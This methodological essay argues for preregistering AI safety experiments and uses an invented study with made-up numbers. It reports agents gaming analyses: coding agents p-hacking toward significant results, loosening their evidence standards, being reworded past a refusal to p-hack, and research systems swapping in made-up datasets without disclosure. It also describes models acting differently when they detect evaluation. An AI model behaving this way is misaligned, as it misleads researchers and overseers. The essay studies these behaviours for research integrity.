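# Preregistering machine learning safety experiments as an independent researcher

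## What preregistration is, and what is different for one person with a repository

Preregistration means fixing a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis before anyone knows the results, and leaving a dated record that other people can check. Most researchers make the record by posting the plan to a registry, a public service that stores dated study plans and restricts later changes to them. Medicine adopted preregistration first, and psychology followed in the 2010s. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry of clinical trials, opened in 2000 and now holds over half a million entries, as Vaccaro notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026). Vaccaro, a researcher at MIT, wants people who run behavioural experiments on AI models to preregister too, and some have started to.

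The record separates confirmatory from exploratory analyses. A confirmatory analysis is a test that the researcher fixed in advance, so its result can count for or against the hypothesis. An exploratory analysis is one that the researcher chose after seeing results. It can suggest a hypothesis but cannot test it on the same data, because the hypothesis came from those data. Preregistration allows exploration, but it is a mistake to report an exploratory finding as a confirmatory one. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) argues that researchers can do this without noticing because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. In one of the paper's examples, a biomedical researcher predicts that a treatment will improve health, finds a benefit on one of five health outcomes, and then decides that this outcome was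 the most relevant to the prediction.

Mixing up the two also invalidates the statistics. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if there were no real effect, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. Someone who runs one test of an effect that does not exist has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Someone who runs twenty independent tests of such effects has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of at least one. If the researcher publishes only the significant result, readers cannot tell whether it came from one test or twenty. Nosek and colleagues point out that counting the tests the researcher ran does not fully solve this, because the data may have influenced which test the researcher chose. With different data, the researcher might have excluded other observations or compared other groups, and found those choices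 just as reasonable. These many defensible ways to analyze a study are usually called forking paths, after a 2013 paper by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken.

P-hacking means trying different specifications (complete sets of choices for a study) until one gives the wanted result, then reporting only that one. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, describe twelve ways of doing it and distinguish it from HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A p-hacker adjusts the analysis until the data fit the hypothesis, while a researcher who HARKs finds a hypothesis that fits the data and writes the introduction as though it had come first. Researchers can do either in good faith, because when several analyses are defensible, it is easy to find good reasons for the one that worked. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's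 Reproducibility Crisis*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to HARKing. They see a version of HARKing in machine learning, where researchers often try various ideas on a benchmark and publish the most promising.

Many AI experiments report a rate with a margin of error and no p-value. The case for preregistration still applies to them, because it can rest on the severity of a test, which is a more general idea than error rates. A severe test would probably show a claim to be wrong if it were wrong. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on the philosophy of statistics, endorses the view of Daniel Lakens and colleagues that a registered plan helps others judge how severe a test was. A test is not severe if the researcher was free to change the measure after seeing the answers, whichever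 statistic they report.

### How failed replications changed psychology

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reports an experiment in which 20 undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track and then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040), although a song cannot change anyone's age. The data were real and the tests were legitimate, but the result depended on choices that a conventional write-up leaves out. The paper also simulated studies with no true effect in which a researcher could choose between two outcome measures, collect more data after a first look, control for gender, and drop one of three conditions. Together, these four common freedoms raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%.

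Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall that everyone knew such practices were wrong, but only "the way it is wrong to jaywalk". They first proposed that authors disclose all their measures, conditions and exclusions. They later favoured preregistration, largely because a sceptic can verify it. They estimate that almost nobody in the field was preregistering in 2010. In December 2015 they launched AsPredicted, a site that turns the answers to eight questions into a time-stamped page, and more than 1,000 people used it in its first year.

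The rest of the field moved towards preregistration because published findings failed to hold up when other people repeated the studies. In a large project from 2015 that Vaccaro summarises, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. The most recent estimate is broader. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The replications had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, and 151 of the claims (55%) produced a significant result in the original direction. The figure was 49% when counted by paper, and also 49% for psychology alone. Effects were also smaller in the replications than in the original studies. In psychology, the median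 correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.11.

Tyner and colleagues stress that a single failed replication does not prove the original wrong, so this result does not show that half of psychology is false. They also expected some decline because they selected only positive results, and thirteen ways of scoring success gave rates from 29% to 75%. The result also doesn't show that p-hacking accounts for the whole gap, since small samples and journals' preference for positive findings push in the same direction. Still, a reader who took a significant result in a good journal as settled would have been overconfident about half the time.

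The evidence that preregistration fixes this is weaker than its popularity suggests. According to Vaccaro, preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect with less p-hacking. But researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful anyway. Nosek and colleagues, who advocate preregistration, conceded in 2017 that there was not yet enough experimental evidence that it makes findings more reproducible.

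### A typical safety experiment on a language model

The researcher chooses every part of an experiment on a language model, starting with the model itself and the prompts. It is best to choose an exact version of the model, because providers update models under the same name. The prompts often include a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's message. The researcher also sets how the model samples its answers, mainly through the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. The outputs then need to be scored. For free-form text, the scorer is usually a judge model, a second language model with instructions on what to count as, say, unsafe or false. Finally, the researcher chooses a statistic that turns the scores into a finding.

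*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a fairly standard safety experiment, tests whether rewording a request changes how safely models respond. Five models from three companies received each prompt with the same system prompt, at temperature 0, with answers capped at 256 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A version of Claude judged the answers. Its maker, Anthropic, had no model among the five. Claude's verdicts on unsafe answers agreed closely with human ones (a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study also tried a simpler scorer that searched for telltale strings of text, which marked under 1% of answers as unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. A researcher who wanted reassuring results could have got them just by switching to this scorer.

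The example from here on is an invented study with made-up numbers. A lone researcher wants to know whether telling a chat model that someone is evaluating its answers makes it give fewer false ones. The researcher asks the model 300 factual questions twice each, once with the notice and once without. A fixed judge model then scores all 600 answers as false or not false. The researcher expects the rate of false answers to fall from 30% (90 answers) without the notice to 20% (60 answers) with it.

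Safety tests assume that a model's behaviour under test tells us something about its behaviour in ordinary use, but a model that can detect an evaluation may behave differently during it, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model said it was being tested so often that the results were unreliable. If simply telling a model that it is being tested cut its false answers by a third, published truthfulness scores might overstate how truthful models are in ordinary use.

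The example also shows how easy both abuses are. If the first wording of the notice makes no difference, the researcher could p-hack by trying six more and reporting only the one that reached significance. If the overall rate does not move but false answers to the medical questions drop, the researcher could HARK by writing the paper as though medical questions had been the main interest all along. The medical result might be real, and the researcher could honestly report it as exploratory, but testing it would take new medical questions.

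### One person, one repository

In a university psychology lab, other people see the order of events. An ethics board approves the protocol before recruitment begins, a recruitment service sends dated invoices, a data manager holds the raw files, and co-authors remember which hypothesis they discussed earlier. None of them is there to check for p-hacking, but a researcher who wanted to backdate a plan would need most of them to keep quiet.

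Someone testing a chat model from home usually works without such people. *Lessons from Luck* (2026), a single-author study of AI agents, had no human participants, and the author used language-model assistants for most of the work, including designing and running the experiment, analyzing the results and drafting the paper. Other AI instances audited the results. The author discloses all of this, and the audits may well have caught mistakes. But the word of an assistant that the author can instruct, restart or replace is weak evidence of when anything happened.

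Cost also used to discourage repeated runs. Recruiting and paying participants makes it expensive to run a human study five times and keep the best one, whereas Vaccaro puts the price of another trial on an AI agent at "seconds and cents". The invented study needs 600 answers and 600 judgements, which would cost $12 at a cent per call, so ten versions would cost $120.

The economist John Horton and colleagues argue that preregistration has little to offer here, because when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro, who quotes them, replies that cheap runs make a long unreported search more likely and so make a registered plan more necessary. On this view, publishing the code does not solve the problem, because others can then repeat the final version of an experiment but still cannot see the prompts and models that the researcher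 tried and dropped.

Vaccaro's reply seems right about the need, but the same low prices make a registration easy to fake. Simmons and colleagues wrote that preregistration makes a researcher "immune to suspicions of p-hacking". That was fair for experiments that take weeks and involve paid strangers. A person with an API key can run the study on Monday, pick the version that worked, register it on Tuesday and run it again on Wednesday. Under Vaccaro's proposed template, researchers would disclose their pilot runs and attest that data collection has not begun, but Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie about both. Even researchers who don't mean to deceive can come close to breaking the rules. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) reports that an earlier study in the same project signed its preregistration on the day of data collection, and describes the temptation to "run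 a few more models" as strong and corrosive.

The problem is worse for a lone researcher, because the plan often never leaves the researcher's own files. One person keeps the plan, code and results in a single repository, a folder in which the program Git records each saved version as a commit. That person can rewrite all three, as well as the commit history and its dates.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of good engineering for a single author who lists no institution. Before the main runs, Zhang put the predictions, pass criteria, prompts and judging scripts into one file per experiment. The file's header contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, and an automatic check blocks any commit in which the hash and contents don't match. Zhang writes that tampering would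 have to be "explicit and visible in the git history". The check protects against carelessness and against quiet edits by anyone who leaves it running. However, the person who owns the check could change a criterion, compute a new hash, paste it into the header and replace the old history with a clean one. Nothing suggests that Zhang did so, but an honest author and a dishonest one could produce identical repositories, so the honest author gets less credit than the work deserves.

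Researchers disagree about how much a Git record of a plan is worth. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) treats the Git timestamp as an "immutable mark". *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) concedes that its plan's freeze date is recorded only in a private repository, with no independent timestamp, and *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026) makes a similar admission about its own commit dates. The latter two are right that Git alone can't independently prove when a plan was frozen.

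An outside registry lets strangers check some of a researcher's claims about timing. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the researchers froze and hashed a set of 900 questions on 22 May 2026 and registered the study five days later on the Open Science Framework, a public registry that they do not control. A stranger can therefore confirm that the plan existed by 27 May. The registration date cannot confirm the statement that no one had queried a model before the questions were frozen.

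## How unreported choices change the result of a model experiment

Forking paths can mislead researchers even if they run only one test and don't search for a favorable result. Gelman and Loken write in their paper's subtitle that the problem can arise "even when there is no 'fishing expedition' or 'p-hacking'". A test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

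Suppose that the 300 questions in the invented study cover ten topics, with 30 questions each, and that the notice about evaluation has no effect. The researcher skims the answers, sees that the history answers changed most, thinks of a good reason why the notice would affect them, and tests history alone. If the answers had come out differently, the researcher might have tested law or geography instead. The researcher ran only one test, but the chance of a false alarm is about the same as if they had tested all ten topics and reported the best result.

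For k independent tests that chance is 1 − 0.95^k, the same sum that gave 64% for twenty tests. For ten it is 40%.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) puts the same argument in terms of conditional probability. If there is no effect and the researcher fixed analysis q in advance, then Pr(p ≤ 0.05) is at most 0.05. But readers only see the p-value for q when the researcher chooses to report q. The relevant probability for them is therefore Pr(p ≤ 0.05 | the researcher chose q), which can be much higher if the researcher tends to choose q when its result looks good.

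A complete log would reveal a p-hacker who tests ten topics and hides nine of the results. In the history example, the researcher never ran the other nine tests, so a log would show nothing wrong. A plan written before anyone saw the answers deals with both cases.

The formula assumes independent tests, but many tests in a model experiment are correlated. Suppose a researcher compares ten wordings of the notice with the same 300 baseline answers. If the baseline happens to contain unusually many false answers, all ten wordings will look effective. False alarms therefore cluster in the same studies, and fewer studies have at least one. If the ten tests were identical, the chance of at least one false alarm would stay at 5%. Sharing a baseline gives each pair of comparisons a correlation of about 0.5, which lowers the chance for ten tests from 40% to about 29%, still almost six times the nominal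 5%. The clustering also means that when a false alarm does occur, several wordings may agree, which makes the result look solid.

### Ten choices in a small study

Vaccaro lists about thirty choices that a researcher experimenting on an AI model can adjust after seeing results. The researcher in the invented study could adjust ten of them, even though the study's design is about as simple as a safety experiment gets.

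The researcher first chooses a model version, and a notice that affects one version may not affect the next. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) found differences between models when they asked whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by a human or an AI. The reviews date from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right answer was always "human". With one of the prompts, two of xAI's Grok models labelled 5% and 6% of the reviews as AI-written, while Anthropic's Claude models labelled none.

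The prompt also affects the result, including parts of it that few people would think to report. In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when it received them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when it received them in batches of ten. A researcher who wanted to announce that AI-written reviews were common could have batched them to save money without reporting it.

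The researcher also chooses decoding settings, including the temperature and a cap on answer length. A low cap can cut an answer off before the model makes its mistake. Some calls fail or return nothing, and the researcher must decide whether to resend them. Resending until a usable response comes back replaces the model's first response with a later one, which may differ in content as well as format.

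A researcher who decides how to count refusals after seeing the results can choose whether the experiment shows an effect. Suppose the model answers all 300 questions without the notice and gets 90 wrong. With the notice, it gives 60 false answers and declines to answer 100 questions. If refusals count as "not false", the rate of false answers falls from 30% to 20%. If refusals are excluded, the rate with the notice is 60 out of 200, or 30%, and the experiment shows no effect. Both rules are defensible, because the first measures how often the model misleads a user and the second measures how often it is wrong when it answers.

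Parsing means turning the judge's reply into a score, and mistakes here are easy to make and hard to spot. For example, a program that searches the reply for the word "false" will also count "not false". The choice of judge can also change the result. Two good judge models can disagree about half-true answers, and a bad judge can miss a lot, as the keyword scorer did in the rewording study.

Researchers also exclude questions, usually because the wording is ambiguous or the reference answer is out of date. These are good reasons, but people tend to look harder for faults in questions whose results went against their hypothesis. Researchers also choose between a statistical test that pairs the two answers to each question and one that treats them as separate groups, and the two tests can give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05.

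The last choice is when to stop adding questions. A researcher whose result is close to significant after 300 questions may be tempted to write 300 more. Testing at 300, and again at 600 if the first result is not significant, raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%.

A conservative count of the options gives the following.

| Choice | Options in the invented study | Number |
|---|---|---|
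| Model version | three dated versions of the same model | 3 |
| Prompt | five wordings of the notice | 5 |
| Decoding settings | temperature 0 or 1 | 2 |
| Retries | resend failed calls once, or leave them missing | 2 |
| Refusals | count as not false, drop the answer, or drop the question from both conditions | 3 |
| Parsing | read the first word of the judge's reply, or search all of it | 2 |
| Judge | three judge models | 3 |
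| Exclusions | keep every question, or drop ambiguous ones | 2 |
| Statistic | paired or unpaired test | 2 |
| Stopping | 300 questions or 600 | 2 |
| All combinations | | 8,640 |

Five of these choices (refusals, parsing, judge, exclusions and statistic) can be changed without collecting new answers from the model under study. They alone allow 72 analyses of a single set of 600 answers. At a cent per call, the answers cost $6 and three judges cost another $18, for a total of $24. Running all 8,640 specifications would take about 86,400 calls, because many specifications share answers, and would cost about $864, or ten cents per specification. The results would be heavily correlated, so they would amount to far fewer than 8,640 independent tests, but a researcher who wants a particular answer doesn't need nearly that many.

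### How far the results can move

Vaccaro tested how much such choices matter with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama) answered five estimation questions. Vaccaro combined these with three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive, or none), three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. Each produced an anchoring index, where zero means no effect and higher values mean a stronger pull towards the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1.

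A researcher could therefore report that language models anchor like people, that they don't anchor, or that they do the reverse, and support any of these claims with real data. Vaccaro points out that reporting several models does not prevent this. A paper could report human-like anchoring in three models from different companies, which would look like a robustness check even if the researcher had picked those three because they agreed. If each of nine models were equally likely to lean either way by chance, at least three would lean in the wanted direction 91% of the time.

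The simulation doesn't show how often researchers would go wrong, and Vaccaro presents it only as an illustration. Some of the choices it varied are part of the phenomenon being studied. For example, a distant anchor may really have a different effect from a near one, and a careful paper would report that as a finding. There is also no correct answer to compare the 2,430 results with.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used existing human labels as an approximate correct answer. They took 37 text-labelling tasks, such as detecting humour or classifying political ideology, from 21 published social science studies. Eighteen language models labelled the texts with a variety of prompts, producing 13 million labels. The team then used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses of the kind that researchers care about, for example that Conservative manifestos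 take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted an error when the models' labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels.

The conclusion was wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models tested, and for half with the smallest. Missed effects were more common than false positives. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for humour detection to over 65% for some ways of classifying ideology, and it approached 70% where the p-value was close to 0.05. These figures assume that the researcher picks a reasonable model and prompt in good faith. Someone who wanted a false result could find a combination of model and prompt that made an effect look significant for 94% of hypotheses with no true effect, and one that reversed the direction of a real difference in 68% of cases.

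The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in error risk, yet a handful of paraphrases was enough to produce a false finding. When a researcher picks a prompt in advance, its errors could go in any direction, and one sensible prompt is about as risky as another. But a researcher who picks after seeing the results can keep whichever prompt happened to err in the direction they wanted.

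Baumann and colleagues distinguish this from p-hacking because the manipulation happens while the researcher is making the data, so the statistical analysis that follows can be flawless. A safety experiment with a judge model has the same weakness, since the judge's labels are the data. In their study, using just 100 human labels and no model labels held false positives to around 10%.

The exact error rates are probably out of date, because the study's models are now more than a year old and it found that more capable models made fewer errors. The study also treats human labels as the truth, although they contain errors. In the peer-review experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, labelled no review as AI-written under any of eleven configurations. Better models seem to leave less room for manipulation on easy labelling tasks, but safety researchers often need a judge for difficult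 ones, such as deciding whether an answer is misleading.

### When an AI agent does the analysis

Many researchers now leave some of these choices to coding agents, which are language models that can read files and write and run code. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists used coding agents regularly. A lone researcher might follow every rule and still publish a p-hacked result, because the agent tried different analyses until one was significant.

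Gunsilius and colleagues gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of runs, with Claude Opus 5.5 at the low end. Some agents adjusted their p-values for the number of tests, but this did not fix the bias, because the data had also influenced which tests they counted. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) found a similar bias in finance. When there was nothing to predict, all four agents had a higher false-positive rate than a conventional test when judging whether their forecasts would beat a benchmark.

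Automated research systems can choose which results to pursue or report partly by test score, even when nobody asks them for a compelling finding. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two open-source systems that carry out machine learning projects from idea to paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both systems try several versions of a project and use an internal scorer to decide which to pursue or report. The scorer should ignore test results, because choosing by test score makes the reported score too flattering. To check whether it did, Luo and colleagues took sets of five versions and reversed their test results, so that the version with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. Agent Laboratory's scorer had picked the version with the best training and validation scores 78.5% of the time, and this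 fell to 43.5% after the reversal. The AI Scientist v2 went from never picking the version with the worst training and validation scores to picking it 49% of the time.

Thomas and colleagues overstate the evidence when they cite this study and Asher and colleagues (2026) to show that AI research systems p-hack "frequently and without human direction". The bias in Luo and colleagues' experiment came from a scorer that could see the test results, a design fault that developers could fix. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had peeked at test data during training or deliberately reported the more flattering metric, although both sometimes swapped in smaller or made-up datasets without mentioning it in the paper. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) cites Asher and colleagues for the finding that coding agents refuse to p-hack but that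 rewording the request can get around the refusal, which is a different problem from p-hacking unprompted.

*Learnings and Pitfalls* describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. In a number of sessions with people who wanted positive results, the agent suggested p-hacking techniques such as removing the readings from bad days. Some users got it to do this by asking whether there were valid reasons to leave out a particular date.

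Larger experiments confirm that instructions strongly affect the result. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets and varied what they told the AI agent about the hypothesis. An AI auditor rejected about a third of the runs as unsound. Among the rest, the share that supported the hypothesis still differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents told that the hypothesis was implausible and agents encouraged to hunt for support. Just telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports a similar jump for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs by default and in 18 of 20 when told to choose the defensible result closest to the hypothesis. It did this partly by loosening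 its standards for support, and in one run it accepted a p-value of 0.10.

There is also evidence that agents can behave well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the raw model calls and code from two projects. The agents started with more marketable claims and gave them up for negative results, which surprised the researchers. Two projects is a small sample, but AI research is much closer to a safety experiment than economics is. Gunsilius and colleagues also saw large differences between agents. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 settled on the same specification every time, while GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked favourable. So a researcher can't know in advance whether an agent will p-hack.

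It is hard to tell from a finished paper which choices the researchers made. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) mapped the choices made in 204 of Bertran and colleagues' AI analyses and in 19 human analyses of the same data. The analyses tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The study found 17 "pivotal forks", choices that at least a quarter of the analyses faced and on which they differed. Of these, the choice of how to estimate the standard errors, a technical detail most readers would skip, best explained whether an AI analysis supported the hypothesis. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the write-up. From the text alone, a reader could recover about 53% of the decisions in the human analyses and 64% in the AI ones. Luo and colleagues found that an automated checker detected problems with 51% accuracy,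 about the same as chance, when it had only the finished paper, and with 74% accuracy when it also had the logs and code.

One advantage of agents over people is that they can be rerun. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on subsamples of the data and measure how much more often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks significant. They use this ratio to correct the p-value, and in simulations the correction brought false positives back to nearly 5%. But the correction only works if the instructions to the agent did not depend on the data. If the researcher reworded the prompt after seeing the first results, rerunning the agent does not repeat the researcher's part of the search.

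### Why a shared test set protects and a custom evaluation does not

Machine learning has its own defence against forking paths, which predates the current interest in preregistration. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers fit candidate models on a training set, choose between them on a validation set, and use a separate test set once to measure how well the chosen model does on new examples. Many people use the test set more than once. Whole fields have tested thousands of models on the same examples, and each attempt is another chance to do well by luck.

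Studies of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and of competitions on the website Kaggle found less overfitting to reused test sets than people had feared. Someone who thinks preregistration is unnecessary in AI research could reasonably cite these results.

The protection probably comes from how little a competitor can change. The organiser picks the examples, the correct answers and the metric before anyone enters, and in many competitions the answers stay secret. Competitors can build a different model to improve their score, but they can't drop the examples that lower it or change the correct answers. Models for the same task also tend to make many of the same mistakes, so their scores are correlated, and a thousand entries carry far less risk than a thousand independent tests.

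Most of this protection disappears when researchers can define the task themselves. Hofman and colleagues give an example from their earlier work on predicting how often people will share a social media post. If the task is to say whether a post will get at least ten shares, accuracy is close to 100%, because hardly any posts do. If the task is to predict the number of shares, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. Researchers could therefore use the same data to report either a strong result or a weak one, and a clean split between training and test data would not prevent this.

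A custom safety evaluation gives the researcher this freedom at every step. In the invented study, one person writes the questions, the reference answers, the notice and the judge's instructions, and can change any of them after a disappointing run. Vaccaro points out that there is no test set to hold out when the experiment is the evaluation. The reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle are therefore weak evidence about custom evaluations.

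The researcher can recover some of the protection by holding back data. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, lets agents search freely for better forecasting methods, logs the search, and then evaluates the methods on data that was set aside. The agents found methods that improved on the original study's benchmarks. In the invented study, the researcher could write 600 questions, develop the notice and the scoring on 300 of them, and leave the rest untouched until the plan is final. A wording that did well on the first 300 questions only by luck would then probably fail on the others. But a wording that works only on this model would still pass, because both halves go to the same model. For this reason, Thomas and colleagues propose running the final test on a model that does not exist yet.

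## Deciding whether to register a study, and which of its claims

Preregistration takes time, because the researcher has to write a plan. In the ordinary kind, the researcher posts the plan and nobody reviews it. Psychologists have used this kind for more than a decade, but the evidence that it works is weaker than its advocates often suggest.

In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) compared the 93 preregistered articles they could find in psychology journals with a random sample of 900 that were not preregistered. From each article they took the first result that addressed the main research question. That result was significant in 64% of the preregistered articles and 79% of the others. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.16 in the preregistered articles and 0.36 in the others.

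The gap is large, but the two groups of articles differed in many other ways. Of the preregistered studies, 55% were replications, which usually find smaller effects than the original studies did. Nearly half were experiments, compared with a fifth of the others. Sixteen were registered reports, whose plans a journal had reviewed. The comparison articles also went back as far as 1912, although Schäfer and Schwarz found no trend in effect sizes over time, which is evidence against age as the explanation. They believe p-hacking and selective publication account for most of the gap, but accept that researchers may preregister when they expect a small effect and want to be sure of publishing it.

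The gap was much smaller in studies that measured the same people under each condition (0.38 against 0.31) than in studies that compared separate groups (0.34 against 0.12). The invented study asks the model every question both with and without the notice, so the smaller gap may be more relevant to it. However, only 26 preregistered studies had this design.

Vaccaro cites Schäfer and Schwarz and two other papers for the statement that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. One of the other two looked at registered reports, so it provides little evidence about plans that nobody reviews. The second, from 2024, does not support the statement. It matched each of 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with an unregistered study from the same year that cited much of the same literature. The share of positive results was 69% with preregistration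 and 68% without. The average effect was somewhat smaller with preregistration (0.29 against 0.36), but chance could easily explain the difference. The preregistered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 against 116), and in more of them the researchers had calculated in advance how large a sample they needed (55% against 23%).

Neither comparison can show what preregistration causes, because researchers chose whether to preregister, and those who did may be more careful anyway. The larger samples could also have hidden a benefit, since they detect more true effects, which could offset a fall in false positives. The 2024 comparison included a check for this and still found no difference. Many of the plans may also have been too vague to rule anything out, or researchers may not have followed them. In any case, the word "preregistered" on a paper is a poor reason to believe its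 result. A plan is useful if it lets a reader check something specific, and a lone researcher should use that standard to decide whether writing one is worth the effort.

### Cheap reruns and open code

The best-known objection to preregistering model experiments is that they are so cheap to run that preregistration doesn't help. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, 2023) argues that registries work for human experiments because each one has a substantial fixed cost. It proposes instead making every experiment reproducible at the push of a button, so that anyone could copy the repository, enter their own API key, and see whether a slightly different framing changed the result.

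Horton wrote that version alone. The conclusion of the February 2026 version, by Horton, Filippas and Manning, no longer includes the objection. They now warn that researchers can "prompt hack", meaning try prompts until one gives the desired response, and they compare this to p-hacking. To counter this, they recommend public code and results for many variants of the prompt. In one experiment, they asked simulated people whether a shop could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They then repeated it in ten other languages, with ten alternative scenarios written by GPT-4, and with ten more that they asked GPT-4 to design to change the answers.

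Leaving the wording to a translator or another model is a good idea, because it takes a choice away from the researcher. But the researcher still chooses the model, the judge and the rule for refusals, and could generate several batches of variants and report the best one.

Horton and colleagues also have a different purpose. They use simulated people to find ideas cheaply and expect someone to test those ideas on real people afterwards, so a false lead wastes one human study. In a safety experiment, the model itself is the subject, and there may be no later study to catch a mistake before people start quoting the result.

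Vaccaro uses meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of published studies, to answer the objection that registration is pointless when an analysis is easy to redo. Reanalysing published studies takes little effort, and researchers can change the result by changing which studies they include. Registries for these reviews, including PROSPERO, now have wide support for this reason. That support doesn't prove that the registries work, but people who know the field evidently don't accept the objection.

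Open code is a stronger alternative, and machine learning researchers already expect it. Readers can use it to find bugs and invented numbers, but it leaves out the versions the researcher tried and dropped, and a p-hacked result can reproduce perfectly. As Thomas and colleagues point out, someone who reruns the reported prompt on the reported model may get the same output, since the researcher picked that prompt for the output it gave. Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers will test other specifications. They are even less likely to do so for an unknown researcher's study, and they may lose the chance if the provider withdraws the model.

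### Surprises in a young field

Many researchers would object that safety research is too young for formal hypothesis tests and that its best findings come as surprises. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) consider this objection for natural language processing (NLP) in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*. Much of the paper is a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who advocates preregistration, and Socart, who is sceptical of it. Socart cites a 2019 study which found that what an early multilingual language model had learned in one language carried over best to languages with a similar structure. Socart asks how the researchers could have foreseen this, or even known to look at structure.

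Zeny replies that such work is exploratory and would not need to be registered. This seems right, and researchers can recognise it themselves. Hofman and colleagues had six doctoral students in machine learning try a preregistration form while building a model to predict depression in teenagers. One student worried that the form would have ruled out an earlier project of theirs, which had led to important insights about how transformer networks behave, but then realised that the project had been exploratory. The trial also suggests that trained researchers need some restraint. Asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six students described going back to the test data in ways that would bias the final figure unless they reported doing so.

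A plan does not need a hypothesis test either. Vaccaro notes that it can instead specify a prediction to score or a quantity to estimate, such as the difference between the two rates of false answers in the invented study.

Some of Socart's other points are stronger. If registration starts to help papers get accepted, supervisors may steer students away from exploratory work. Socart also suspects that people who have publicly predicted a result will defend it more stubbornly. Søgaard and colleagues offer no data on this, but it is plausible. A researcher can guard against it by stating in the plan which result would count against the prediction.

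Søgaard and colleagues also tell a story about two researchers, Ann and Bob, who both expect a technique to beat its rivals. Both find that a rival does better. Ann publishes this as though she had predicted it, so her paper is misleading about where the hypothesis came from. Bob looks for other datasets until his favourite wins, and his paper misleads readers about which technique works. They conclude that researchers whose plans fail should be free to relabel the work as exploratory, which would give them less reason to act like Bob.

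Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring preregistration only for confirmatory work in areas where mistakes have serious consequences, such as medical or legal systems. They argue that elsewhere other researchers soon correct errors, and that stricter checks would lose true findings along with false ones. Mistakes in safety research often have serious consequences too. If the invented study reports an effect that isn't real, some evaluators will waste time on it. If another study wrongly reports that a safeguard works, a company may rely on that safeguard. Søgaard and colleagues also assume that reviewers must approve the plan before work begins, which is a more demanding procedure than the one discussed here. Filling in a form on a registry takes much less work, so it can be worthwhile when less is at stake.

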